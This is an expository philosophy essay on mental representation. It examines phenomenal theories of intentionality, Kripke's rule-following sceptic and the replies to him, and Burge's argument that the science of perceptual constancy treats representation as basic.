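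Mendelovici also points out that seeing something as a certain shade of blue doesn't let us infer anything about wavelengths. This is weaker evidence than the facts about similarity, because people who think about water can't infer anything about hydrogen either, even though they are thinking about H2O.

But if colour experiences don't represent properties of reflected light, it is unclear whether anything has the qualities they do represent. In *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, a review of Mendelovici's 2018 book, Woodward explains that on Mendelovici's view nothing does. She holds that nothing has the redness we experience, so every experience of red is mistaken. Woodward can just about believe this of colours, but he finds it harder to believe that what grief feels like is only the false representation of a quality that no person or thing has ever had.

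Both sides have to attribute some error to experience. Tracking theories base content on what our states respond to in the world, so they allow that colour experience may be right about surfaces but misleading about how they resemble one another. Mendelovici's theory implies that colour experience is wrong about every surface. She may still be right about what the experience represents, since people can represent things that don't exist. But the mismatches between colour experience and surfaces don't favour her theory strongly enough to settle the dispute.

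### Beliefs during dreamless sleep

Anna goes to bed believing that there is milk in the fridge. Ben drinks the milk during her dreamless sleep, so her belief apparently becomes false while she has no conscious experience. Piccinini considers the phenomenal theory a "nonstarter" as a general account of intentionality, because so much intentionality is unconscious.

Defenders of the moderate version reply that Anna's belief derives its content from conscious states. They disagree about how:

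- Searle thought that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have a conscious state with the relevant content. Anna's belief is about milk because, if she woke and considered the matter, she would consciously think that there was milk.
- Horgan and Tienson appeal to the way an unconscious belief interacts with conscious states.
- Uriah Kriegel appeals to an ideally rational interpreter. Anna's belief is about milk because such an interpreter would take it to be, and the interpretation would be a conscious state with its own content. The interpreter only has to be possible.

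Kriegel's reply covers even states that could never become conscious, such as those in early vision. But the interpreter needs evidence. If she has to rely on Anna's behaviour and the state of her brain, she is in the same position as the Martian, and may be unable to tell whether Anna is thinking about cows or undetached cow parts. Pautz (2008), in *The Interdependence of Phenomenology and Intentionality*, suggests evidence that the Martian lacked. On his view, Anna's beliefs and desires are those that make the best sense of all her actual and possible experiences, including her inner speech and her experience of acting. The interpreter can then hold the contents of Anna's perceptions fixed when interpreting everything else.

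Mendelovici and Bourget defend the strong version, which can't treat Anna's belief as a derived kind of intentionality. According to Woodward, Mendelovici holds that the sleeping Anna isn't in any state that represents milk. We can still say that she believes there is milk, because she is disposed to accept that she represents this. The early stages of vision represent things only in a looser sense, by tracking them. People with *blindsight*, which results from brain damage, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. Mendelovici thinks they probably have experiences they are unaware of.

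Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, justify this partly by defining their subject, as in their reply to Piccinini, as what we notice in ourselves. They deliberately leave beliefs that nobody is thinking about out of their central examples, because we can't observe them in the same way. The definition is reasonable, but if Anna wakes and walks to the fridge with her mind on something else, we explain what she does by her belief that there is milk in it, and that belief can be false. Most of the philosophers in this debate wanted to explain what makes that possible. If only the looser kind of representation is involved, then Piccinini and the teleosemantic theorists may be right about such beliefs, and the phenomenal theory is about something else.

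### Thoughts that hardly feel like anything

Even conscious thoughts can be hard to explain by appeal to experience. Anna may think in passing that democracy is fragile, with little in her mind except those words. Her experience seems to contain much too little to determine what democracy is. The same is true of a thought about a particular individual, such as Alexis, the pet frog in Woodward's example.

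Mendelovici replies that the content Anna is aware of is only a sort of mental tag. The tag stands for a richer content if Anna would judge, after enough reflection, that the tag amounts to that content. The richer content is what she really means, although strictly speaking she doesn't represent it, and she may rarely or never bring all of it to mind.

The reply is plausible as a description of casual thinking, but it weakens the argument about rabbits, which depends on our feeling the difference between thinking of rabbits and thinking of their undetached parts. If most of our concepts are thin tags, then our dispositions largely determine what we mean, but defenders of the phenomenal theory had said that dispositions don't determine this. Mendelovici could answer that these are dispositions to make conscious judgments, in which the richer content appears. That answer doesn't cover contents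 that never become conscious.

### Building content out of sensations

Even if these objections have answers and experiences are the source of all other representation, we can still ask why an experience with a certain feel represents anything. In *Phenomenal intentionality: reductionism vs. primitivism*, Woodward (2018) complains that philosophers have often argued that felt character guarantees content without explaining why or how. He makes an exception for Farkas and Farid Masrour.

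Farkas (2013), in *Constructing a World for the Senses*, starts from the fact that perception seems to present a world outside our bodies, which exists whether or not we experience it. Masrour, in *Phenomenal Objectivity and Phenomenal Intentionality*, contrasts this with moods, which seem to present only the state of one's own mind. Farkas argues that perception seems to present an outside world because of how simpler sensory features fit together, and that these simpler features aren't about anything. Both emphasise how experience changes as we move. When Anna walks round the cup, its visible shape changes in an orderly way, and when she walks back, the changes reverse. Because of such patterns, the cup seems to exist whether or not she experiences it.

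Kenneally (2018), in *Intentionality from Structure*, develops a similar account and compares sensations to paints. No dab of paint is about anything, but an artist can arrange dabs into a picture of a battle. The comparison helps show how a whole might have content when its parts don't. But on the usual view, the picture depicts a battle only because its painter and viewers can already represent battles, and an experience can't get its content from an audience.

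*A Structuralist Theory of Phenomenal Intentionality* (White 2023) quotes two objections from Woodward. He asks why being aware of a pattern in one's sensations should amount to having something presented to one at all, and, if it does, why these objects and properties are presented rather than others. Woodward thinks the reductive accounts have no answer. He proposes that some experiences have content and others don't, and that it is a brute fact which contents the former have.

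White defends the reductive side. He asks us to imagine a creature whose whole experience is an unchanging, uniform red, and another whose experience is a chaotic swarm of colours. Neither creature's experience could give it any idea of a world apart from itself. When sensations are both complex and orderly, they seem to come from stable things that exist independently, rather than being random or self-generated. White thinks this is why they are about such things. How we group sensations also matters. For example, the same marks might look like a "B" or like a "1" followed by a "3", depending on what we expect.

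This answer to Woodward's first question may assume what it should explain. Sensations can *seem* to come from something independent when they don't, as they do if Anna is hallucinating. So the seeming already has an accuracy condition, and White has used one intentional state to explain another. The repaired version of Carnap's definition had a similar fault, since it relied on belief. White could drop the seeming and appeal to the orderly pattern alone, but then Woodward can ask his question again, because it isn't obvious why an orderly pattern should be about anything.

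White largely concedes the second question, why an experience has the particular content it does. Natural selection can explain why we group sensations so that we seem to see something like an edge, since edges mattered to our ancestors. But it can't explain why the result represents an edge rather than undetached parts of an edge. White says that every version of the phenomenal theory must end with the brute fact that experiences with this feel have this content. If something other than the feel explained the connection, that would determine the content, and the phenomenal theory would be false. So White and Woodward disagree less than it seems, since they agree that the explanation of particular contents eventually stops and differ over whether it is inexplicable that some experiences have content and others don't.

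The reductive accounts also have a limited scope. Farkas thinks that perceptions get their intentionality from simpler features that lack it, but that thoughts do not. Even if she is right about Anna's experience of the cup, the intentionality of Anna's thoughts about democracy either needs another explanation or can be taken as primitive.

### Pautz's hallucination

Pautz gives a reason to think that no construction out of contentless sensations could succeed. Suppose someone who has never seen colours or shapes hallucinates a red ellipse, an orange circle and a green square. If she can have beliefs at all, she can now believe that red is more like orange than green. The hallucination explains why she can, and Pautz thinks it necessarily gives her this ability.

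Pautz uses the name Harold for any property of her that doesn't consist in a relation to colours and shapes, such as a rate of neural firing or a purely inner feel. To say that having Harold simply enables her to think about red and orange, rather than about tetrahedrons or elephants, would be to accept a "magical theory" of intentionality. Pautz concludes that the hallucination must be a relation to colours and shapes. He argues that the best account makes it an intentional relation, more basic than belief, because people can hallucinate things that don't exist, and even things that are impossible.

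On this view, having the experience and representing the colours and shapes are the same thing, so neither can explain the other. Pautz prefers to treat the relation as primitive. He accepts that the physical facts about a person determine which contents she experiences, but denies that any single rule specifies how. Without such a rule, he faces Boghossian's puzzle about molecules and opinions for each experience separately, and it is unclear why this is less magical than Harold.

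### Whether naturalism favours tracking theories

Tracking theorists object that consciousness is at least as puzzling as representation, whereas scientists already accept causes and evolutionary histories. Mendelovici and Bourget reply with a dilemma. They take the objection to rest on *ontological naturalism*, the doctrine that only mindless physical things and things composed of them exist.

They argue that ontological naturalism gives us no reason to reject the phenomenal theory. If consciousness consists of the kinds of things ontological naturalism allows, then a theory that explains representation by consciousness is as naturalistic as any other. If it doesn't, then ontological naturalism is false, because consciousness certainly exists, and a theory can't be at fault for conflicting with a false doctrine. They add that naturalists should also follow scientific method, which means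 fitting the evidence, and that tracking theories don't fit it in cases such as aspartame.

The dilemma is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the phenomenal theory just for mentioning consciousness. It is weaker as an argument that naturalists should prefer the theory. If consciousness turned out to be a kind of tracking, both theories would be true, and the argument about aspartame would have to contain a mistake. If consciousness is basic, we have to accept it whatever we think about representation. We could then use it to explain representation without assuming anything more, but only if no further basic facts are needed to connect experiences with their contents. On Woodward's view, we need those facts as well as the basic facts about consciousness.

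Whether the phenomenal theory explains representation or only moves the mystery therefore depends on two things, the link between feel and content and the status of consciousness itself:

| How content relates to felt character | If consciousness has a physical explanation | If consciousness is basic |
|---|---|---|
| They are identical | Representation has a physical explanation | Representation is basic too |
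| The structure of experience produces content | Representation has a physical explanation | Representation has an explanation that ends in consciousness |
| Certain feels have certain contents as a brute fact | Consciousness has an explanation, but its link with content doesn't | Neither consciousness nor its link with content has an explanation |

Identifying original intentionality with consciousness looks like the most complete explanation of why they go together, just as nobody needs to ask why water always accompanies H2O. But if consciousness is basic, this identity makes original intentionality basic too, which turns the phenomenal theory into metaphysical primitivism about original intentionality. Woodward also doubts the identity. When he looks up at the corner of his white office, the walls and ceiling show many different shades, yet they all look the same white. He thinks his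 experience involves whiteness in two ways, as something he feels and as something he attributes to the walls.

Only the structural accounts would explain representation by consciousness while taking consciousness as basic. But they haven't yet answered Woodward's first question without relying on a seeming that is already about something. A physicalist can hope for one of the two physical explanations of representation in the table, but she would first need a physical explanation of consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether one is possible.

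According to Mendelovici and Bourget, Pautz argued in a later work that the phenomenal theory commits us to primitivism about intentionality. His own primitivism covers only sensory experience. He suggests that Anna's belief that 68 plus 57 is 125 is simply part of the best interpretation of her experiences, such as those of doing sums and giving answers. If that isn't enough to settle what she means by "plus", a primitivist might also have to treat meaning something by a word as basic, even though it has no sensory quality she could notice.

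## Whether meaning something can be a primitive state

Suppose that every number Anna has ever added was smaller than 57. Someone asks her what 68 plus 57 is, and she answers 125. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who says that she should have answered 5. The sceptic doesn't dispute that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. He suggests that Anna has never meant addition by "plus". She has meant *quaddition*, which Kripke defines like this:

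- If both numbers are smaller than 57, the result is their sum.
- Otherwise, the result is 5.

All of Anna's past answers fit quaddition as well as they fit addition. If she meant quaddition by "plus" and wants to keep using the word the same way, she should say 5.

Kripke thought this suggestion was crazy, but he also thought that if it is false, some fact about Anna must make it false. The sceptic lets her cite anything she has ever done, thought or felt, and assumes that her memory is perfect. He is therefore asking whether any fact settles what she meant, not how she can be sure of it. *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) defends this reading, and quotes Kripke's remark that even an omniscient being would find no fact that distinguishes the two hypotheses. The sceptic starts with the past only because he and Anna need to understand each other's words to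 have the conversation. If no fact made it true that she meant addition yesterday, the same holds for what she means today.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, uses the word "green" as an example. Perhaps Anna has always meant *grue* by it, which applies to green things until some future date and to blue things after it. Every leaf she has called green so far was also grue.

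Kripke's sceptical problem applies to thoughts as well as words. Colin McGinn doubted that Kripke could extend the argument to concepts, but Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, replies that thoughts have conditions of correctness just as words do. If Anna thinks that 68 plus 57 is 125, something must make this a thought about addition, and the sceptic can go through the same candidates again. Wright (2012) likewise describes the problem as primarily about content, affecting rules only because they have contents too.

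### What an answer must do

Kripke set two conditions on any fact that Anna cites in reply. It must pick out addition rather than quaddition, which means determining the right answer to infinitely many sums that she has never considered. It must also show how she is justified in answering 125 rather than just guessing.

Philosophers disagree about what the second condition requires. McDowell's *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) observes that we naturally think of meaning as a kind of contract, so that learning a word obliges us to use it in certain ways later. Others deny that meaning creates obligations. If Anna says "5" as a joke, her answer is wrong, but she doesn't seem to have failed in any duty. Boghossian takes the condition to require only that we could tell which uses of a word are correct from whatever gives the word its meaning, which adds little to the first condition.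 Martin Kusch's more demanding reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), requires that what Anna means guide her when she answers.

Anna might say that she remembers learning as a child to add two numbers by counting out a heap of marbles for each, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant *quount*, which gives the same results as counting except for heaps like the ones she needs now. If she explains "count" by a further instruction, he can reinterpret that too.

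Anna might say instead that meaning addition has a special feel. Wright agrees with Kripke that this wouldn't help, because it is impossible to see how a feel could settle the answers to an endless number of sums. Anna would also have to remember which meaning went with the feel, which is what the sceptic has challenged her to show. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to extend the phenomenal theory from colours and shapes to arithmetic.

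David Lewis accepted the obvious reply, that adding is a way of going on as before when the numbers get big and quadding isn't. On his view, some properties are objectively more natural than others, and people mean the most natural thing that fits how they use their words. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both the properties in laws of nature and mathematical functions such as addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Anna knows what she means without working out which functions are natural. This second objection seems weaker, since she also knows that she has a headache without knowing what in her brain makes it so. Lewis's proposal therefore remains a rival to the view that meaning is primitive, though it needs an account of why adding is more natural than quadding.

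### What Anna would say

The reply philosophers discuss most is that Anna means addition because of her *dispositions*, or what she would say if asked. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, Anna would have answered 125 last week if anyone had asked. Boghossian counts causal theories of content as versions of this view. Kripke raises three problems for it.

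Anna's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Everything Anna would ever say then fits both addition and quaddition.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover endless cases. A glass on Anna's shelf would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, though nobody will ever get it there. Boghossian answered in 2015 that we can imagine the glass near Alpha Centauri without changing anything about the glass, but to imagine Anna adding the enormous numbers, we might have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the capacity to become world champion. Kripke made a similar point,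 according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*. We have no idea what someone would say if we added extra matter to their brain, and they might go mad.

Blackburn also appealed to procedures. Anna adds long numbers column by column, and she could in principle repeat the same few steps for numbers of any length. Most people would probably give the sceptic this answer. But using a procedure means following a rule, and the sceptic will ask what makes it this procedure rather than one that changes after a trillion columns. Kripke likewise rejected the suggestion that Anna is like a machine that embodies addition.

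**Dispositions include mistakes.** Suppose Ben always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked to add 19 and 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he seems to mean some other operation, for which 28 is the right answer.

Jared Warren therefore counts only what people would say in normal situations, when they are clear-headed rather than, say, drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who reliably gives sums might still mean something other than addition and be getting it wrong every time. To rule this out, Warren would have to specify that in normal situations the person means addition. But he could deny that such a person is possible, since on his theory anyone with the right dispositions means addition. A harder case for him is someone who keeps forgetting to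 carry even when clear-headed.

**Dispositions concern what people will do.** If Anna means addition, she *should* answer 125 if she wants to use the word as she has meant it, but she might be careless and answer something else. Kripke thought almost all objections to the dispositional view came down to this one. Wright similarly compares understanding a word to an ability rather than a disposition, because trying to fit one's behaviour to a rule is different from merely behaving in a way that happens to fit it.

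The last problem is serious if meaning has to guide or oblige people, but less serious on Boghossian's more modest reading. On that reading, if Anna's dispositions did pick out addition, 125 would be correct simply because it is the sum. The finiteness of dispositions is the more basic difficulty because it arises on every reading.

### The reply that Kripke called desperate

If no fact about Anna settles what she means, the sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke found this "insane and intolerable", and looked in Wittgenstein for a way to live with the argument. On the view he found there, no fact makes it true that Anna means addition, but we may say that she does if her answers agree with ours often enough. But that is itself a rule, and if no facts determine what rules require, then nothing determines when we may say it. Wright concludes that to accept the sceptic's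 argument is to "uncage a tiger" that nobody can then contain.

The remaining option is to say that Anna just does mean addition. Her meaning it is a state of its own kind, which doesn't consist in what she would say, in any feeling, or in anything else. Kripke admitted that this might be impossible to refute, but he called it desperate and made two objections:

- The state is completely mysterious. It has no special feel, yet Anna is supposed to know, fairly confidently, that she is in it.
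- Anna's mind is finite. She hasn't thought of every sum separately and doesn't have room to store them all. It is hard to see how a finite state could settle the answers to all of them, or why nobody could interpret it as a state of meaning quaddition.

McGinn replied that the sceptic assumes that meaning can't be irreducible. He also noted that Kripke seems happy to leave meaning unreduced in his other work. Boghossian develops the point, arguing that even if we can't explain meaning in other terms, it doesn't follow that there is no meaning. The sceptic must add either that only naturalistic properties are real, which was the disputed part of Fodor's argument, or that something is wrong with irreducible meaning in particular. In Boghossian's view, Kripke didn't defend the first claim and barely tried to defend the second.

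Boghossian changes the proposal in one respect. He finds it implausible that there is a separate primitive state for each word, because he thinks words get their meanings from thoughts in roughly the way Grice proposed. In his view, we must instead take the content of thoughts as primitive.

In reply to Kripke's first objection, Boghossian says that nobody has a satisfactory explanation of how we know our own thoughts. The dispositional view may even be worse off, since Anna would apparently have to work out what she thinks from evidence about how she tends to behave. Wright answers the second objection with the example of an ordinary intention. Suppose he intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. His intention applies to an endless number of possible trespassers, though he hasn't thought about each of them, and he knows what he intends without inferring it. So we already believe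 in finite states that cover endless cases and that people know about directly.

The sceptic will ask what makes this an intention about trespassers, rather than about trespassers until some future date and postmen after it. Wright admits that our ordinary notion of intention might be incoherent, but says the sceptic hasn't shown that it is. The example therefore defends the primitive state against Kripke's charge that no such state is possible, but it doesn't explain how one is possible.

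### Two remaining costs

Wright thinks there is a harder puzzle about self-knowledge. Meaning addition is like being brave in that later behavior can count against it. If Anna runs away at the first sign of danger, she wasn't brave after all, and if she starts confidently answering "5" whenever the numbers get big, we will doubt that she ever meant addition. But people usually have a special authority about what they mean that they don't have about whether they are brave. It is puzzling that Anna can know so easily what she means now if it has to fit what she does later.

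His own solution is that Anna's best judgment about what she means or intends helps to make the fact what it is, somewhat as people's judgments make a hat fashionable, rather than detecting an independent fact. Boghossian objects that judgments can't be the source of all content, because something must first make them judgments about one thing rather than another. The objection seems right, so primitivists still have no explanation of this kind of authority. They could say that it is simply in the nature of meaning that people know what they mean, but that only restates the puzzle.

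The other problem concerns supervenience. Boghossian argued in 2015 that, because people's dispositions are finite, if there is a definite fact about what they mean, it can't supervene on facts that don't involve meaning. Suppose someone matched Anna in every respect apart from meaning, including every answer either of them could ever give. If none of this settles whether a person means addition, then one of them might mean addition while the other meant a kind of quaddition that differs only for the enormous numbers, and neither could ever do anything that revealed the difference.

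Primitivists don't have to accept this. Some, such as William Child, hold that primitivism is consistent with meaning supervening on other facts. But they must then say that Anna's brain, history and surroundings guarantee that she means addition, though no one can see how. This is another case of Boghossian's puzzle about molecules and opinions.

### Refusing the demand

McDowell and Barry Stroud think it is a mistake to look for the fact the sceptic wants. According to McDowell, the sceptic assumes that whatever is in Anna's mind is like a signpost, which points nowhere until someone interprets it. Any interpretation would then be another signpost. McDowell concludes that understanding a word can't in general be a matter of interpreting it. When Anna hears "68 plus 57", she understands a question about addition, without first having something in mind that might equally be about quaddition.

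Stroud argues that the sceptic demands facts that someone could recognise without understanding a language, and rules for getting from those facts to what it is correct to say. No facts could satisfy this demand, because someone who didn't yet understand anything couldn't understand the rules.

These replies are good answers to a sceptic who reinterprets every instruction. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the first of Kripke's conditions alone raises a simpler question, which doesn't depend on interpretation or on how anyone learns a language. Given what Anna means, some answers to "68 plus 57" are correct and others aren't, and we can still ask what makes this possible. McDowell and Stroud can refuse to explain it in other terms, but they haven't shown that the question is confused.

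McDowell also holds that meaning is possible only within the shared practice of a community. Boghossian asks how he could know this. McDowell would have an obvious reason to believe it if he thought that being correct *consists* in agreeing with other people, but he rejects that view, and just thinking about the concept of meaning doesn't reveal any need for a community. *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity* (2022) argues that McDowell's position makes what a rule requires depend too much on us.

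In *Semantic primitivism* (2006), Kusch examines four philosophers who answer the sceptic by taking meaning as primitive: Boghossian, McDowell, Philip Pettit and Wright. He argues that at least three of them are closer to the sceptic than they think. This fits his interpretation of Kripke's own response, which accepts the sceptic's argument, as a form of primitivism too.

Claudine Verheggen agrees that nobody can reduce meaning to anything else, but she thinks philosophers can still look for conditions that anyone who means something has to meet, even if those conditions can't be stated without mentioning meaning and don't add up to a definition. She develops Donald Davidson's *triangulation* argument. To have standards of correctness, a person must be aware that she could be mistaken. Verheggen thinks a person can get this awareness only by using language with someone else about a world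 they share. For example, Anna might say that there is milk in the jug, Ben might say that it is oat milk, and they can then look at the carton.

This condition is substantive, because it implies that Swampman, who has never talked to anyone, has no thoughts when he first appears. Verheggen also argues for the condition instead of just asserting it, so she has an answer to the question that Boghossian put to McDowell. The weak step in her argument is the claim that only conversation can make someone aware of error. A person who lived alone could apparently reach for what she took to be a berry, find that it was a pebble and realise that she had been wrong. Verheggen would presumably reply that we are already assuming that this person has thoughts about berries. Even if the condition holds, it doesn't explain what makes Anna mean addition rather than quaddition, since people who meant quaddition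 could talk to each other too.

### Being guided by a rule

Wright and Boghossian both defended irreducible meaning against Kripke, but later found that it leaves a difficulty unsolved. Even if Anna is in a primitive state of meaning addition, we still have to understand how that state leads her to say 125 for the right reason, rather than just coming before the right answer.

Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following without Reasons*, considers a simple model of following a rule. The rule tells Anna what to do in certain circumstances, she recognises that she is in those circumstances, and she acts accordingly. The model works well for a rule such as "If the milk smells sour, pour it away", but badly for the most basic uses of words. If the rule is "If something is blue, call it 'blue'", Anna has to recognise that a cup is blue before she can apply the rule to it, so she must have the concept of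 blue before she can use the word. Wright thinks that Wittgenstein refuted this picture, on which people have concepts first and then learn labels for them. He concludes that in basic cases "we do not really follow" anything.

Boghossian's version, from 2012, doesn't depend on whether concepts come before words. Suppose Anna accepts a general rule for adding. To get from the rule to the answer 125, she has to infer what the rule requires in this case. But to infer is to follow a rule of inference, and she would have to make another inference to apply that rule, so she would never reach an answer.

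The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kripke had already seen this problem, and presents it as a conflict between three claims:

1. What Anna means by "plus" must guide her when she uses the word.
2. It is possible to interpret her state of meaning something by "plus" in more than one way.
3. If it is possible to interpret something in more than one way, it can't guide anyone.

McDowell would reject the second claim. That removes the conflict, but it doesn't tell us what it is for Anna's state to guide her.

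Alexander Miller uses McDowell's ideas to reply to both Wright and Boghossian. He thinks both wrongly put an extra step between accepting a rule and applying it. Wright adds the application of an earlier concept, and Boghossian adds an inference. According to Miller, Anna can go straight from the rule to the answer because other people have trained her in a practice of following such rules. He doesn't think we can explain this training or practice without mentioning meaning.

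Miller's reply stops the regress. People must do some things without first working out that they should, or they would never do anything. But it does little to explain the difference between following a rule and merely acting in line with one. A parrot trained to say "blue" when it sees blue cups also says the word without first working out that it should. Miller can say that the parrot hasn't joined a practice in his sense, because he has described practices in terms of meaning. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain what guidance is beyond the claim that people who understand words have it.

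### Ginsborg's simpler attitude

Hannah Ginsborg looks for a position between reducing meaning and taking all of it as primitive. She starts with a child who has been repeating what adults do with numbers but doesn't yet understand the instruction "add 2". After "36, 38, 40", the child says "42". A parrot could also be disposed to say this, but on Ginsborg's view the child also takes "42" to be *appropriate*, as the number that fits what came before. The child can take this attitude without having any rule in mind, so the attitude doesn't depend on meaning anything. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*, and proposes that to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to take those uses to be appropriate.

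This would give Anna a new reply to the sceptic. Even if she granted, for the sake of argument, that she used to mean quaddition, she could still insist that 125 is the appropriate way to go on from her earlier answers. Her answer would be more than a reflex, but she wouldn't have to find a past meaning to justify it.

*Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* makes three objections to Ginsborg's view. First, Anna can remember only a small part of how she and her teachers have used "plus", so it is doubtful that she knows what her new answer is supposed to fit. Second, she and Ben have heard and given different answers in the past, yet 125 is right for both of them. Third, people's past answers include mistakes. A child might have counted "12, 14, 15, 16" on the way to 40, and we still want "42" to be the appropriate next number. To set the 15 aside as a slip, though, we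 seem to need the rule the child was supposed to follow, and Ginsborg can't appeal to that rule.

The first objection is the least convincing. People can often tell that a note fits a tune without being able to recall how the tune began, and Ginsborg could say that Anna's sense of what is appropriate works like this. The objection about mistakes is harder to answer, and the sceptic's original problem also returns. Anna will never have an attitude to sums of numbers that are too long for her to read. If the correct answers are the ones she is disposed to find appropriate, nothing settles the answers to those sums, just as on the dispositional view. If some answers are appropriate whether or not she could ever find them so, Ginsborg's primitive normativity has to cover endless cases that no one has considered, which is what Kripke found mysterious about a primitive state of meaning addition.

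## Whether cognitive science treats representation as basic

Vision scientists routinely describe the brain as representing colours, edges and distances without waiting for an answer to Kripke's sceptic, and some of their theories are very successful. So perhaps we should find out what representation is by looking at what these descriptions contribute to explanations.

Three philosophers take this approach and reach different conclusions. Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that the science of perception treats representation as basic, and that philosophers should accept this. Frances Egan argues in "How to Think about Mental Content" that the scientific theories themselves are mathematical, and that talk of representing things in the world is a useful commentary on them. Daniel Dennett thinks that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict by treating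 you as a rational agent.

### A blue cup under two lights

Suppose Anna's blue cup stands on a white table by the window. In the evening she switches on a lamp whose light contains much more red than blue. The light reaching her eye from the cup changes a great deal, but the cup still looks blue. This is an example of *perceptual constancy*, the ability to perceive something as staying the same while the stimulation of the senses varies. People have similar abilities for shape and size. A square table still looks square as Anna walks around it, although its image on her retina changes.

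Colour constancy is hard because the light reaching the eye depends on the lighting as well as the surface. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the cup reflects 60% of blue light and 20% of red, and the table reflects 90% of both. Daylight supplies 100 units of each colour, while the lamp supplies 40 units of blue and 160 of red.

| | Blue light reaching the eye | Red light reaching the eye |
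|---|---|---|
| Cup in daylight | 60 | 20 |
| Table in daylight | 90 | 90 |
| Cup in lamplight | 24 | 32 |
| Table in lamplight | 36 | 144 |

Under the lamp, the cup sends Anna more red light than blue. In daylight, a brownish cup that reflected 24% of blue light and 32% of red would send her the same light. The light from the cup therefore doesn't determine what colour the cup is. Burge calls this the *underdetermination problem*, and he thinks the main task of a perceptual system is to overcome it.

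Comparing the cup with the table helps. The cup sends two-thirds as much blue light as the table in both daylight (60 to 90) and lamplight (24 to 36), and two-ninths as much red light in both. A visual system that responded to these proportions would respond to the cup the same way under both lights. Real colour vision is more complicated, but it also has to rely on what is usually true, such as that neighbouring objects are in the same light.

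Burge uses the term *formation principles* for the laws by which patterns of light give rise to perceptions. These laws favour likely causes of a pattern over unlikely ones. Perceivers don't apply them in reasoning, and on Burge's view the visual system doesn't represent them either, just as the planets don't represent the laws they move by.

Because the principles rely on what usually happens, they sometimes lead to mistakes. Suppose a hidden lamp shines on the cup alone, while the table stays in daylight. The cup sends 24 units of blue and 32 of red, and the table sends 90 of each. A brownish cup in daylight would produce exactly the same result, so Anna mistakenly sees the cup as brownish, even though her visual system is working as it always does.

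### Why a thermometer is different

Burge thinks cases like this show why the science of perception needs accuracy conditions. Psychologists want to explain how people see the real colours of things from such ambiguous light, and when they fail. To do so, they class Anna's illusion with the experience of someone who is actually looking at a brownish cup. The two experiences have the same content, but it is accurate only for the person looking at the brownish cup.

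Burge thinks that a state represents something only if explaining it without the notions of accuracy and inaccuracy would leave something out. The height of the mercury in a thermometer does not meet this condition. The mercury rises because heat makes it expand. When we make the thermometer, we can put it in melting ice and write "0" wherever the mercury stops, so it cannot stop at the wrong place. We may later call a reading accurate or inaccurate, but we can explain the mercury's height completely without using either word.

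On this basis, Burge distinguishes sharply between perceiving and merely sensing. Many organisms have states that vary with light or temperature and help them survive, but in his view only a system with perceptual constancies represents anything by perception. He is confident that constancies are sufficient for perceptual representation and conjectures that they are also necessary.

De Sá Pereira's *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* reports Burge's view that the concept of representational content has been firmly established in cognitive psychology since the 1970s. Burge calls representation and accuracy "scientific primitives" and considers it "probably pointless and hopeless" to try to reduce them, though he accepts that representation "might be somehow reducible" in principle. He is therefore an explanatory primitivist, but his position doesn't require metaphysical primitivism.

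### Burge's arguments against reduction

Burge thinks philosophers look for a reduction mainly because they find the mind mysterious, and he sees no mystery. He regards psychology as a successful science whose central notions are no more suspect than those of any other. Vicente replies in *Burge on representation and biological function* that the properties other sciences study at least seem to have explanations in terms of physics, while it is hard to see how anything physical could be about something else. He adds that philosophers can look for a reduction even if the mind doesn't seem mysterious to them, because nobody knows how far the sciences fit together. One way to find out is to test whether the properties one science studies are really those of another.

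As a further reason for trying to reduce representation, Souza Filho (2024) argues in *A Teleosemantic Response to Burge’s Attack on Semantic Reductionism* that we shouldn't accept more basic ingredients of the world than we need, so we have reason to find out whether representation consists of ones we already accept. He discusses heat, which physicists eventually explained as the motion of molecules. He admits that he is assuming this principle of simplicity, and that it supports only attempting a reduction, not predicting that it will succeed. He also agrees with Burge that a scientific notion can be legitimate without a reduction. Explanatory primitivists can be satisfied with that, but it doesn't make reduction pointless.

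Burge's most important argument is against teleosemantics. Suppose an animal bolts at every sudden sound. There is usually no danger, so on Burge's view the animal is usually misrepresenting its surroundings. But running away costs little, and occasionally it saves the animal's life. Vicente sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Doing something is a biological function of a state only if it is an effect for which natural selection favoured the state.
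2. Natural selection favoured the alarm state for making the animal run, not for representing accurately.
3. So representing accurately is not a biological function of the state.

Vicente considers the reply that the animal makes no mistakes because it represents only that there has been a sound, but he doesn't rely on it. The animal may also bolt at a passing shadow or a sudden change of colour, which suggests that it represents something more general, such as a sudden change nearby. Whatever it represents, false alarms could still be good for the animal. So he agrees with Burge that accuracy and usefulness don't always go together.

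But Vicente argues that representation is still biological, because a single process of selection can give a state two functions. He relies on Dretske's idea that a state can acquire the function of indicating something when it starts to control behaviour. Once natural selection favours the link between the alarm state and the animal's legs, the state has the functions of making the animal run and of indicating the sudden changes that usually accompany that state.

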